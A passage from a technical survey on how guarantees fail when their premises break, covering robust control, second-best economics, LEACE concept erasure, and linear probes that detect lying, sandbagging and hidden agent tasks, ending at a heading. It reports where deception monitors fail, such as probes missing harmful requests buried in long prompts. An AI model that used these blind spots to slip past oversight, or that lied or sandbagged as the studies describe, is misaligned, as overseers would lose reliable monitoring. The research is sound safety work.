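
m > 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

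If q and σ are both 1, the controller fails once its commands are 5.6% stronger than predicted. That threshold falls to 0.7% when both are 100, and to about 0.01% when both are 10,000. However small the error, some choice of q and σ gives a controller that is optimal for the model but unstable on the real machine. Doyle added that engineers had often regarded such settings as a way to make controllers less sensitive.

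Every controller in this family tolerates some error, and an engineer can calculate how much. But no single tolerance is guaranteed for the whole family, so an engineer can't tell how much error a controller tolerates just from knowing that it is optimal. Doyle concluded that designers have to test each design.

He also suggested designing the filter for noise that the system does not have. For his machine with q equal to 1, the filter can be designed on the assumption that disturbances enter at the same point as the commands. If their assumed strength is raised from 1 to a million, the commands can have up to six times their predicted effect before the system becomes unstable, rather than only 8% more than predicted. The filter is no longer optimal for the real noise, but the controller can tolerate a substantial modelling error.

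The field of robust control, which grew up around 1980, made the modelling error part of the theorem. For each frequency ω, the engineer states the largest relative error ε(ω) that the model might have, and then looks for a controller that keeps every machine within this range stable. With one command and one measurement, it is enough that

|T(ω)| · ε(ω) < 1 at every frequency,

where T(ω) is the factor by which the controlled machine, according to the model, magnifies an oscillation that someone asks it to follow. The controller must also be stable on the model, and the error must not add any instability of its own. In Doyle's example with q and σ equal to 1, the magnitude of T is 17.9 for a constant signal. The condition therefore excludes a constant error of 1/17.9, or 5.6%, which is just where his controller fails.

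This is close to a stability bound, although it guarantees only that the machine stays stable, not that it performs well. The engineer also has to find ε(ω) from experiments or knowledge of the machine, and a large ε(ω) requires a small T(ω), so the machine follows rapid commands less closely.

### The theory of the second best

According to a central theorem of economics, markets allocate resources efficiently under certain ideal conditions, such as that no firm has the power to set prices and that everyone pays for any harm they cause to others. Real economies violate many of these conditions. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that satisfying more of them does not necessarily bring an economy closer to the ideal outcome.

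Suppose a product costs 20 per unit to make, and each unit causes 50 in pollution damage. Buyers will purchase Q units at a price of 100 − Q. The ideal conditions are that firms compete, which pushes the price down to their cost, and that they pay for the pollution. The net benefit in the table is the product's value to buyers minus the production cost and the damage.

| Market | Firms pay for pollution? | Units produced | Net benefit |
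|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | No | 40 | 400 |
| Competition | No | 80 | −800 |
| Monopoly | Yes | 15 | 337.5 |
| Competition | Yes | 30 | 450 |

Satisfying both conditions, competition and a full pollution charge, gives the best outcome, but if a monopoly currently pollutes for free, satisfying only one makes things worse. A monopolist restricts output to keep the price high, which also limits pollution, and competition removes this restraint. The monopolist's output is only 10 units above the ideal, and a full pollution charge cuts it to 15 units below.

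Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when one ideal condition cannot be met, meeting the others is generally no longer best. Economists find the ideal conditions by maximizing welfare F within the limits of production, written Φ = 0. This gives Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good i, where Fᵢ and Φᵢ are the effects of slightly more of good i on F and Φ, and n is a good chosen for comparison. Lipsey and Lancaster added the constraint that one equality is off by a fixed factor, F₁/Fₙ = kΦ₁/Φₙ with k ≠ 1, and maximized again. The conditions for the other goods then contain extra terms for how each good affects the broken equality. The original conditions are still right only in the special cases where those terms vanish.

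The best policy may therefore be to violate a second condition deliberately. If nobody can break up the monopoly, a pollution charge of 20 per unit, less than half the damage, leads it to produce the ideal 30 units. But to set that charge, the government has to know the demand for the product and the firm's costs as well as the damage. Counting how many conditions hold doesn't show which policy is best. Likewise, when an alignment method has several false assumptions, making one of them true may make the method worse if its error was offsetting another's.

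### How people found the failures

Of the three fields, only robust control produced a usable bound on how far the premises were violated. Engineers could do this because they can measure the size of a modelling error, such as when a rudder is 10% stronger than the model assumes. Cryptographers had no comparable measure of how random a hash function is, so Arnon and Yogev changed what the model allowed an attacker to do. In economics, violations interact, so reducing one can increase the overall loss.

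The lack of attacks on random-oracle schemes counted as evidence because skilled people were looking for them, but the search was slow. In 1998 Halevi suggested that some schemes with proofs in the model might be insecure in undiscovered ways, and thought this would become less likely the longer no attacks appeared. The attack on systems in real use came 27 years later. Control theorists had used LQG for well over a decade before Doyle published his example, although its algebra fits on a page. Economists had the general theorem early, but could not tell from it which actual policies were doing harm.

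Failures also differ in how easily people notice them. An unstable controller makes an aircraft swing more and more widely. An engineer can provoke this in a simulation by increasing m, then change the design before anyone flies the aircraft. A forged proof passes the same check as a genuine one, so the people who accept it see nothing wrong. But once a researcher demonstrates the forgery, anyone can reproduce it, and developers can change the protocol. After an economic reform, nobody can observe the same economy without it, so economists may argue for years about whether it helped.

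Alignment methods also differ in how easily their failures can be detected. A researcher can detect that a concept has survived erasure by training a nonlinear reader, much as an engineer tests a controller by increasing m. But a reward model's high score for a bad answer looks just like one for a good answer, so someone has to judge the answer independently to discover the mistake.

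## What does provable concept erasure guarantee once readers are not linear?

Activations *linearly guard* a concept when, under a convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant guess. LEACE guarantees this property, and its short proof makes clear which predictors, losses and data the guarantee covers.

### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* proves that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same average activation. Suppose a yes-or-no concept is present in a fraction p of cases, and the average activation vector is μ₁ when it is present and μ₀ when it is absent. The covariance between the activations and the concept is then p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), which is zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

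The proof uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex loss, the average loss over several scores is at least the loss of their average. A linear predictor gives an input with activations x the score b + w·x, where b is a number and w is a list of weights. Its average score within a class is therefore b plus w times that class's average activation. If both classes have the same average activation μ, they both have the average score b + w·μ. Applying Jensen's inequality within each class shows that the predictor's loss is at least the loss from always guessing b + w·μ, so the predictor can't do better than the best constant guess.

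The converse also holds. If the averages differ, adding a small weight in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ to the best constant guess lowers the logistic loss, because scores then rise more, on average, when the concept is present.

To equalize the averages with the smallest possible edit, LEACE replaces x by

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is now the average over all the data. The formula subtracts this average and multiplies by W, which *whitens* the activations: it rescales and mixes them until they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. P then keeps only the part that varies with the concept, which for a yes-or-no concept lies along a single direction. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from x.

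Whitening matters because activations can be correlated with one another. In an example from *LEACE*, one activation is +1 or −1 at random, the concept is independently +1 or −1, and a second activation is the sum of the two. Only the second activation correlates with the concept. Setting it to zero removes the concept but changes the activations by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with a copy of the first activation, which removes the concept just as completely and reduces that distance to 1. Some methods for steering generative models delete one direction without whitening. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that such a deletion is a special case of LEACE if the activations average zero and are already white.

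### From a linear reader to a network

Extending the guarantee from linear readers to a network M requires a class of readers V that *LEACE* calls "expressive enough relative to M". This condition holds when V contains every possible reader, because processing an input cannot add information about a concept that the input lacks (the data-processing inequality).

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) points out that the inequality does not generally hold for a restricted class of readers. A nonlinear layer can make information linearly readable when no linear reader could use it before, which would explain how galaxy size became linearly readable again one layer after erasure. Linear guardedness throughout a network therefore requires erasing at every layer. Each eraser changes what the later layers compute, so *LEACE* fits the erasers one at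 a time from the first layer onwards, using activations that the earlier ones have changed.

### Equal averages with visible differences

Suppose an activation x is −1 or +1, equally often, when a concept is absent, and −3 or +3, equally often, when it is present. Both averages are zero, so x already linearly guards the concept and LEACE leaves x unchanged. But x² is 1 when the concept is absent and 9 when it is present, so a reader that computes x² can detect the concept every time.

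Squaring isn't necessary to beat chance. If the concept is present half the time, a reader that answers "present" whenever x is above 2 is right in all the absent cases and half the present ones, or 75% overall. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because the number of errors is not convex. With a convex loss, the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of their losses. Suppose the concept is present and a reader answers "present" when its score is above zero. A score of −3 is an error and a score of +1 is not, so they average half an error, but their average score, −1, is a whole error. A logistic regression would not find the threshold at 2, because its training minimizes a convex loss, and that loss is lowest when it gives every case a probability of 50%.

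The accuracy of a simple threshold can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Suppose x is −1 in 99% of the absent cases and +99 in the rest, and +1 in 99% of the present cases and −99 in the rest. The averages are again both zero, but a reader that answers "present" whenever x is positive is right 99% of the time. The example depends on rare extreme values to balance the averages, which real activations may not have, but the theorem does not exclude them.

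Ravfogel and colleagues therefore define a separate property for accuracy, which holds if the best linear classifier is less than ε more accurate than the best constant guess. When half the examples have the concept, this property limits how much a yes-or-no linear classifier's rate of "yes" outputs can differ between examples with the concept and examples without it. If ε is 0.01, the two rates differ by at most two percentage points. LEACE does not guarantee this property, so a developer who needs it has to test the accuracy of linear classifiers.

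### Linear classifiers in sequence

Erasure also doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier trained on the erased activations for some other task will hide the concept. Researchers had assumed it would because the classifier is linear, but Ravfogel and colleagues found that only its scores are linear in the activations. The label it outputs is the class with the highest score, and choosing the highest is not a linear operation.

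In the earlier example, the concept is present when two activations have the same sign. A linear classifier with four labels can give each combination of signs its own label, and a second linear classifier can then recover the concept from the label. This works whenever flat boundaries can divide the activations into regions that each contain only one class, provided that there are enough labels. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a classifier with only two labels cannot leak a guarded yes-or-no concept in this way, under a simplifying assumption about the probabilities that the classifiers output.

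They tested this on short biographies, using activations from the language model BERT after a linear method had erased gender from the activations. They trained two classifiers together so that the second could predict gender as well as possible from the first one's labels. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. These labels did not correspond to professions or anything else useful, and ordinary classifiers that distinguished two professions leaked much less. The experiment proves that linear parts can recover an erased concept, but it does not show that ordinary training will make them do so. It is still relevant to language models, which choose each word using the same kind of classifier with thousands of labels.

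A milder problem appeared in *LEACE*, which used ordinary training on similar biographies. Before erasure, a linear classifier named the right profession for 79.3% of people, and its success rates for men and women in the same profession typically differed by 0.198. Erasing gender reduced this gap to 0.084 and the accuracy to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised the accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This can happen because linear guardedness requires equal average scores for men and women overall, but not within a single profession such as nursing.

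### Data that did not fit the eraser

LEACE equalizes the averages of the examples used to fit it, and the averages of new examples will differ slightly. He and colleagues estimate how much this matters. Suppose that n examples with d activations each went into the fit, that a fraction p of them had the concept, that each class follows a bell curve, and that the concept was easy to read before erasure. A linear reader that somehow knew the best remaining direction would then rank a random case with the concept above a random case without it with a probability of about

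Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. With 768 activations and a concept present half the time, this gives 0.65 for 10,000 examples, 0.55 for 100,000 and 0.52 for a million. Real readers do worse, since they have to estimate the direction from data of their own.

This is the mildest way the guarantee fails. The violation and its effect both shrink as the fitting data grow, much as in a stability bound. But the estimate assumes that new cases come from the same source as the fitting data. It also depends on the number of examples with the concept, so a rare concept needs a much larger dataset.

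### Leakage among cases with the same label

More serious leaks can occur among cases that share a task label. He and colleagues studied a hospital that wants to share activations from chest radiographs so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The hospital also wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. In their 19,237 radiographs from New Zealand, 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore score 0.886 when ranking images by how likely they are to show a tube, where guessing scores 0.5.

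Most of the leak remained after LEACE when He and colleagues compared only patients with the same diagnosis. A reader scored 0.771 on this comparison, down from 0.870 before erasure. Linear readers also had some success within these groups, scoring 0.606. Two common checks had nonetheless suggested that the activations were safe to share. In the first, a linear reader scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theorem ensures. In the second, the best reader of the activations scored 0.804 on new patients, which is less than the diagnosis alone achieves.

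Their face experiment shows how general this is across four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. One attribute in each pair was the task and the other was the secret. They settled their hypotheses before looking at the main data, which covered 8,142 people. After LEACE, readers that knew the task label averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 within the task groups, depending on the model. They kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of the advantage over guessing that readers had on the original activations. Most of this advantage was nonlinear. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear reader scored 0.579 overall and 0.619 on the pairs with the strongest association.

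Changing the eraser cannot remove the linear part of this leak entirely, because the two goals conflict. Suppose a linear score detects pneumothorax and reveals nothing more about the tube, so it averages 1 for every patient with a pneumothorax and 0 for every patient without one. Its average is then 0.88 among images with a tube and 0.11 among images without. LEACE has to make these averages equal. If the score is still to separate the diagnoses by 1, images with a tube must score 0.77 lower than images without a tube and with the same diagnosis:

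| Average score | No chest tube | Chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |

Both columns now average 0.11, as linear guardedness requires. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to guess whether there is a tube. The score is also worse at its task, since a patient with a pneumothorax and a tube now scores only slightly above a healthy patient. He and colleagues proved that if the task and the concept are associated, activations can satisfy linear guardedness both overall and within each task group only by losing all linear information about the task.

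As predicted, LEACE impaired linear detection of pneumothoraces in the radiographs. A linear detector's score for ranking treated pneumothoraces above images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614, while its score for untreated ones fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. Nonlinear detectors lost little, because LEACE had made the association undetectable to linear readers without removing it.

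Which kind of guardedness is better depends on who will use the activations. A hospital that shares them for diagnosis already accepts that the diagnosis will be known, so it needs protection within each diagnosis. He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which equalizes the averages within each task group and leaves the overall difference in place. It needs task and concept labels only for fitting. On the radiographs, a linear pneumothorax detector scored 0.907 overall on the original activations, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. Leakage within a diagnosis was almost the same for both erasers. On the faces, only strongly associated pairs benefited, and the benefit across all 85 pairs did not pass the significance test chosen in advance. TC-LEACE does not protect against nonlinear readers.

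An apparently stricter method made the leak worse. It subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube from every image with one. Part of that difference is the appearance of a pneumothorax, so the subtraction introduces a detectable difference between images with and without a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. In the main radiograph model, a nonlinear reader's score within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944.

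### Erasure against every reader

An eraser stops every possible reader only if its output is statistically independent of the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that such an output can keep at most H(X|A) bits of information about the original representation X, where A is the concept. H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

The activation x takes the values −1, +1, −3 and +3 with equal probability, so it carries two bits, one of which is the concept. A perfect eraser can therefore keep at most one bit. An eraser that keeps only the sign of x reaches this limit, since it removes the concept completely and keeps the other bit. LEACE keeps both bits, so the concept remains in the activation.

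In principle, then, perfectly erasing a yes-or-no concept need not remove much other information, but finding an eraser that achieves this is difficult. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that each occurs only with the concept or only without it, and that the eraser's designer knows how common each one is. The proposed eraser keeps as much other information as theoretically possible if the two classes have the same set of probabilities, attached to different representations. When the probabilities differed in experiments on artificial data, it still removed the concept but kept less of the other information. For real embeddings, the distributions have to be estimated from samples, so the erased representations are no longer certain to be independent of the concept.

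The number of bits that survive erasure also does not show whether they are useful. Imagine biographies that reveal only gender and whether someone is a surgeon or a nurse, with all four combinations equally common. An eraser could output 0 for female surgeons and male nurses, and 1 for male surgeons and female nurses. The output is independent of gender and keeps the maximum of one bit. But on its own it is useless for predicting profession, and anyone who knows the profession can use it to work out the gender.

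Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trained a network to produce a new representation from which a second network, also given the concept, can reconstruct the input. They proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and the new representation is independent of the concept, then the new representation keeps as much information as any representation independent of the concept can. The surgeon-and-nurse code satisfies both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the input is independent of the concept. They call this assumption "idealized", and it does not hold in real biographies, where profession and gender are associated. In their simulations, small departures from it did only a little harm. They also proved a bound on how much other information survives when the reconstruction is imperfect.

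However, the theorem assumes the protection a user wants. One of its premises is independence, which means that no reader can learn anything about the concept. Training only pushes an estimate of the dependence towards zero, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reach the ideal.

There is a true stability bound for approximate independence, and it covers every reader. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the representation and the concept and the distribution they would have if they were independent. If it is at most ε and the concept is present half the time, then a standard inequality of information theory, Pinsker's, implies that no reader can be right more often than

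1/2 + √(ε/2).

The bound is 60% for an ε of 0.02 and 51% for an ε of 0.0002. The data-processing inequality extends it to all later layers of a network. But using the bound requires a reliable value of ε, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes that mutual information is hard to estimate from limited samples.

Practical methods therefore minimize a measure of dependence that is easier to estimate. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) use a measure based on correlations between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the concept. With a suitable choice of functions, this measure is zero only when the representation and the concept are independent. Some earlier methods computed many nonlinear features of the activations and then applied linear erasure to those features, but this stops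 only readers that are linear in the same features. On three text datasets, their method, Obliviator, brought the nonlinear readers they tried close to chance, while the best earlier methods left them 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

Task accuracy usually fell as erasure became more complete, by an amount that varied with the model and the data. It fell less when the eraser had task labels indicating what to preserve. With those labels, completely erasing gender from a DeepSeek language model's representations only mildly reduced accuracy in predicting professions. Two older nonlinear methods reduced profession accuracy almost to chance when applied to GPT-2. Unbalanced samples worsened the trade-off between erasure and accuracy. The measure can detect only dependence that is smooth enough to show up in a finite sample.

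*LEACE* includes a conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, so that every reader a tester trained would fail but a reader with the key would succeed. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such encodings, but because they are possible, failing to read a concept doesn't prove that the activations are independent of it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes erasure against nonlinear readers as "largely an open problem".

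### Uses that the linear guarantee supports

The guarantee fits best when a developer controls what reads the activations. If the only reader is a linear model with a single output, such as a score for loan applicants, LEACE ensures that the average score is the same for both groups on the fitting data, and approximately the same on new data from the same source. The developer still has to check the decisions based on the score, and whether applicants with the same repayment record receive similar scores.

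LEACE is also well suited to measuring how much a network relies on linearly encoded information. For this use, the proof that LEACE makes the smallest edit is as important as the proof of linear guardedness. An older method, SAL, also removes all linear information about parts of speech, but in the LLaMA experiment in *LEACE* it raised the prediction error to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. SAL's error was higher because it damaged other information too, so using SAL alone would have led to a large overestimate of how much the model relies on parts of speech.

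Researchers can also use linear guardedness as a common standard for comparing erasers. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares how well different methods preserve the task when they leak equally little to linear readers. It separately reports what nonlinear readers recover and what linear readers recover within each task class. It presents the results as better preservation of the task, not complete removal of the concept.

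The guarantee is not enough when strangers will receive the activations, since they can train any reader they like and may already know the task label. It is also not enough to support the claim that a language model can no longer use gender, unless there is separate evidence about how the model represents gender.

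## What does a linear probe show if not every concept is a linear direction?

Researchers usually get evidence about how a model represents a concept from linear probes. A probe computes a score, w·x + b, from the activations x at one layer. Researchers fit the weights w and the number b to labelled texts so that the score is high for texts with the concept and low for texts without it. The probe classifies a text as having the concept when the score is above a chosen threshold.

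Suppose a linear probe trained on lies and honest answers gives a new answer a high score. To conclude that the model represents this answer as a lie, a researcher has to assume that the model represents lying as a direction in activation space, that the two groups of training texts differ only in whether they are lies, and that the new answer resembles those texts. The probe can fail if any one of these assumptions is false. A nonlinear probe might help if the model doesn't represent lying as a direction, but it would do little about badly chosen training texts.

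### Concepts that are not directions

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The survey describes a strong form of the hypothesis, which applies to all the features that a network uses, and a weak form, which applies only to some.

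Researchers have found clear counterexamples to the strong form. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year each as points around a circle. Three other models represent numbers along a spiral when they add two-digit numbers. Some recurrent networks use concentric layers, like those of an onion, to store the position of each item in a sequence.

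The circle shows why a successful probe is weak evidence of a linear representation. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, a probe that points at Monday gives Monday a score of 1, Sunday and Tuesday 0.62, and the other days less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Monday. A second probe can pick out the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But no linear probe can pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together, because a straight line can only cut one arc off a circle. The best linear probe classifies five of the seven days correctly. The activations determine the day exactly in all three cases, so the probe's success depends on how the researcher groups the days.

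In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which might have suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers labelled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead.

No counterexample can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that the concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that anyone making such a claim should name the model, layer, concept and data, and the largest average error ε they will accept. The claim is true if some linear function of that layer's activations predicts the concept with an average error of at most ε. A probe can confirm this directly, but only for that model, layer, concept and dataset. Showing that the model uses the information takes more than a probe. It requires an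 intervention, such as erasing part-of-speech information from LLaMA.

There is some theoretical reason to expect linear directions, but the existing proofs apply only to a language model's last layer, because they rely on the formula that turns that layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. In experiments, linear probes tend to work best in the middle layers, and the nonlinear representations that researchers have found were most often in the last one. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

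### Storing a concept and reading it

Even if a network stores every concept as a direction, a linear probe may be unable to read it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two properties. Let zᵢ be the strength of concept i in a text and aᵢ the direction in which the network stores it. The activations are then the sum of all the zᵢaᵢ, and a probe with weights bᵢ returns

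bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over the other concepts j.

The second term is interference. The probe bᵢ reads concept i exactly only if bᵢ·aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ is at right angles to the directions of all the other concepts.

Suppose a network stores "cat" in the direction (1, 0) and "happy" in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The probe (1, −4/3) reads "cat" perfectly, since it scores 1 on the first direction and 0 on the second, but it points 53 degrees away from the "cat" direction. Garg and colleagues prove that, given enough neurons, a probe can read a concept accurately while pointing almost at right angles to the concept's direction. They also prove that this cannot happen if the probe and concept vectors both have lengths close to 1. In general, though, the weights of a good probe do not show which direction the network uses to store the concept.

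When a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, some of the concepts must interfere with each other. Let m be the number of concepts and k the largest number present in any one text. With nonlinear probes, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover every concept. Garg and colleagues prove that with linear probes, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), which is nearly quadratic in k. A network could therefore store all its concepts as directions and still have too few neurons for linear probes to read them all, so a failed linear probe does not show that the concept is stored nonlinearly.

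### A test for a whole layer

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026), by the same three researchers, proposes a way to test the hypothesis without choosing concepts in advance. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. Earlier work had found that these dictionaries changed with the random seed, and that a general feature often split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew. Those findings seemed to be evidence against the idea that the directions are properties of the model.

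Peng and colleagues assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of a few basic directions. They prove that larger dictionaries should then recover more of these directions, starting with the most common in the training texts. Many features of a small dictionary should therefore reappear in every larger one, and dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap. General features that are lost when they split into narrower ones should also eventually return alongside the narrower ones.

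The tests used two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, whereas the directions from a standard statistical method mostly did not overlap. The two largest dictionary sizes were best at recovering every level of three hierarchies, including places and species.

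These results are good evidence that much of the structure is stable, but they do not show that every concept is a linear direction. A sparse autoencoder can only describe activations as sums of directions. If a network represents the days of the week as a circle, the autoencoder might still learn a separate direction for each day, and those directions could reappear in every larger dictionary.

### Labels that capture something else

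The second assumption, that the labels isolate the concept, can fail when a probe gets perfect scores. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, collected lies and honest answers from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct about 12 facts in each of three fields: geography, science and history. A linear probe trained on one field separated lies from honest answers in the other two with an AUROC of 1.0 in all six combinations. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing.)

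All the lies came from prompts that asked the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned to recognize the game. A probe that did only that would also have scored 1.0, but it would have been useless against a model that lies without being asked to play. In a harder test, Nyoma changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies, using a version of the activations that different models can share. The average score fell to 0.821, which suggests that the probes had learned more than how to recognize the game prompts, but doesn't show how much of the perfect score came from recognizing them.

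Better labels can rule out such shortcuts one by one. For its FIBS dataset, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) takes conversations in which the assistant has either lied or told the truth and adds a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". It includes both a true and a false reply in each case, so neither the word "yes" nor an earlier lie reveals whether the last reply is false. It also balances the numbers of true and false examples and controls for length.

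They also narrowed the concept. It is hard to establish whether a model intends to deceive, so they apply the label only to statements that the model has reason to treat as false, usually because the conversation already contains the truth. A probe trained on these labels is not meant to detect misleading answers that are literally true.

### Transfer to new kinds of lie

A probe can separate lies from honest answers well in every dataset it trains on and still fail on a new one. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B mainly on a general collection of lies and tested them on four unfamiliar kinds. In one, the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. The linear probe's average AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. A linear probe trained on half of each test dataset averaged 0.93 on the other half.

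Those two probes also read different activations, because the second one read the model's state after a follow-up question about whether it had just been deceptive. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on the general collection and had it read the same follow-up activations, it averaged 0.41, so the gap is larger in this fairer comparison. Training on other lies had produced the wrong direction, but a linear probe could recover the information in each dataset, so the failure to transfer doesn't count against linear representation within any one of them.

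On the false denials of dangerous knowledge, the linear probe scored about 0.13, meaning it ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies about 87% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents such a denial as the reverse of an ordinary fabrication. But the probe might have responded to another difference between the two datasets, such as caution about harmful topics. Reversing the probe's sign would raise the score to 0.87, but one would need labelled examples of these denials to know to do that.

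In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for a direction that does transfer. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-played deception, then tested them on two datasets about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

| Test dataset | Trained on role-play | Trained on the test dataset |
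|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

They then restricted the role-play probe to a few of the 100 directions along which its training activations varied most. With 8 to 15 well-chosen directions, it nearly matched the probes trained on the test data. But choosing them required labelled examples from the test datasets, which a developer facing a new kind of lie would not have. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of the training texts alone, its score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

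*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) derived directions from the differences between characters played by Llama 3.2-3B. The model answered questions as honest characters, such as a whistleblower, and dishonest ones, such as a spin doctor. Probes that read only the three main directions of difference transferred better than ordinary probes across most pairs of datasets, but sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. We would expect this if ordinary probes get some of their accuracy from clues specific to one dataset. Some test sets had only 22 to 40 examples, so individual scores are rough.

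### What richer probes gain

In the Mistral experiment, a nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one, though it should have helped a lot if nonlinear representation were the main problem. The nonlinear probe, which also used products of pairs of activations, averaged 0.42, against 0.47 for the linear probe. On a second model, Gemma-2-27B, it did slightly better than the linear probe, but both stayed close to guessing.

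Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better transfer with 152,980 training transcripts from 28 sources. They tested whether their probes could detect when an AI agent was pursuing a hidden task alongside the one its user had set. The simplest of their four designs averaged linear probes from several layers, and the most complex was a small transformer that combined information from many layers and words. On most of the larger models, all four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the two designs that combined information from many words scored 0.98, a small neural network 0.94 and the linear probes 0.89.

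The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full training set. The experiments also used larger models and a different way of questioning them, so the improvement over the Mistral results cannot all be attributed to the data. Still, Hollinsworth and colleagues show that linear probes can transfer well, and that a richer design helps considerably on some models and very little on others.

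### Long inputs to Gemini

Google DeepMind found that probes failed to transfer for a reason that had little to do with the concept. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe gives each token (a word or part of a word) a linear score and averages the scores over the prompt. It missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in long ones, where the harmful request was surrounded by whole repositories of code.

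Averaging alone can produce this result. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 5 and each ordinary token scores −1. The request averages 5 on its own, but a 10,000-token prompt that contains it averages −0.94, even though the harmful tokens score as high as before.

Taking the highest score instead of the average has the opposite fault. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of a million tokens will set off the alarm 63% of the time. The results for several designs show the trade-off:

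| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

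The first two probes train their linear weights the same way and differ in how they then combine the scores, so information about attacks was still linearly readable in long prompts. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it too failed on long prompts until the developers trained it on some, which raised the cost of training 22-fold. Their preferred design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, without needing long prompts in its own training.

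No design was best on every kind of data. The ten-token probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks. The linear probe with a running average missed 5.41% of them but raised false alarms on 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. Correcting a probe for one known difference between training and use does not show how well it will work under another.

### Steering along a direction

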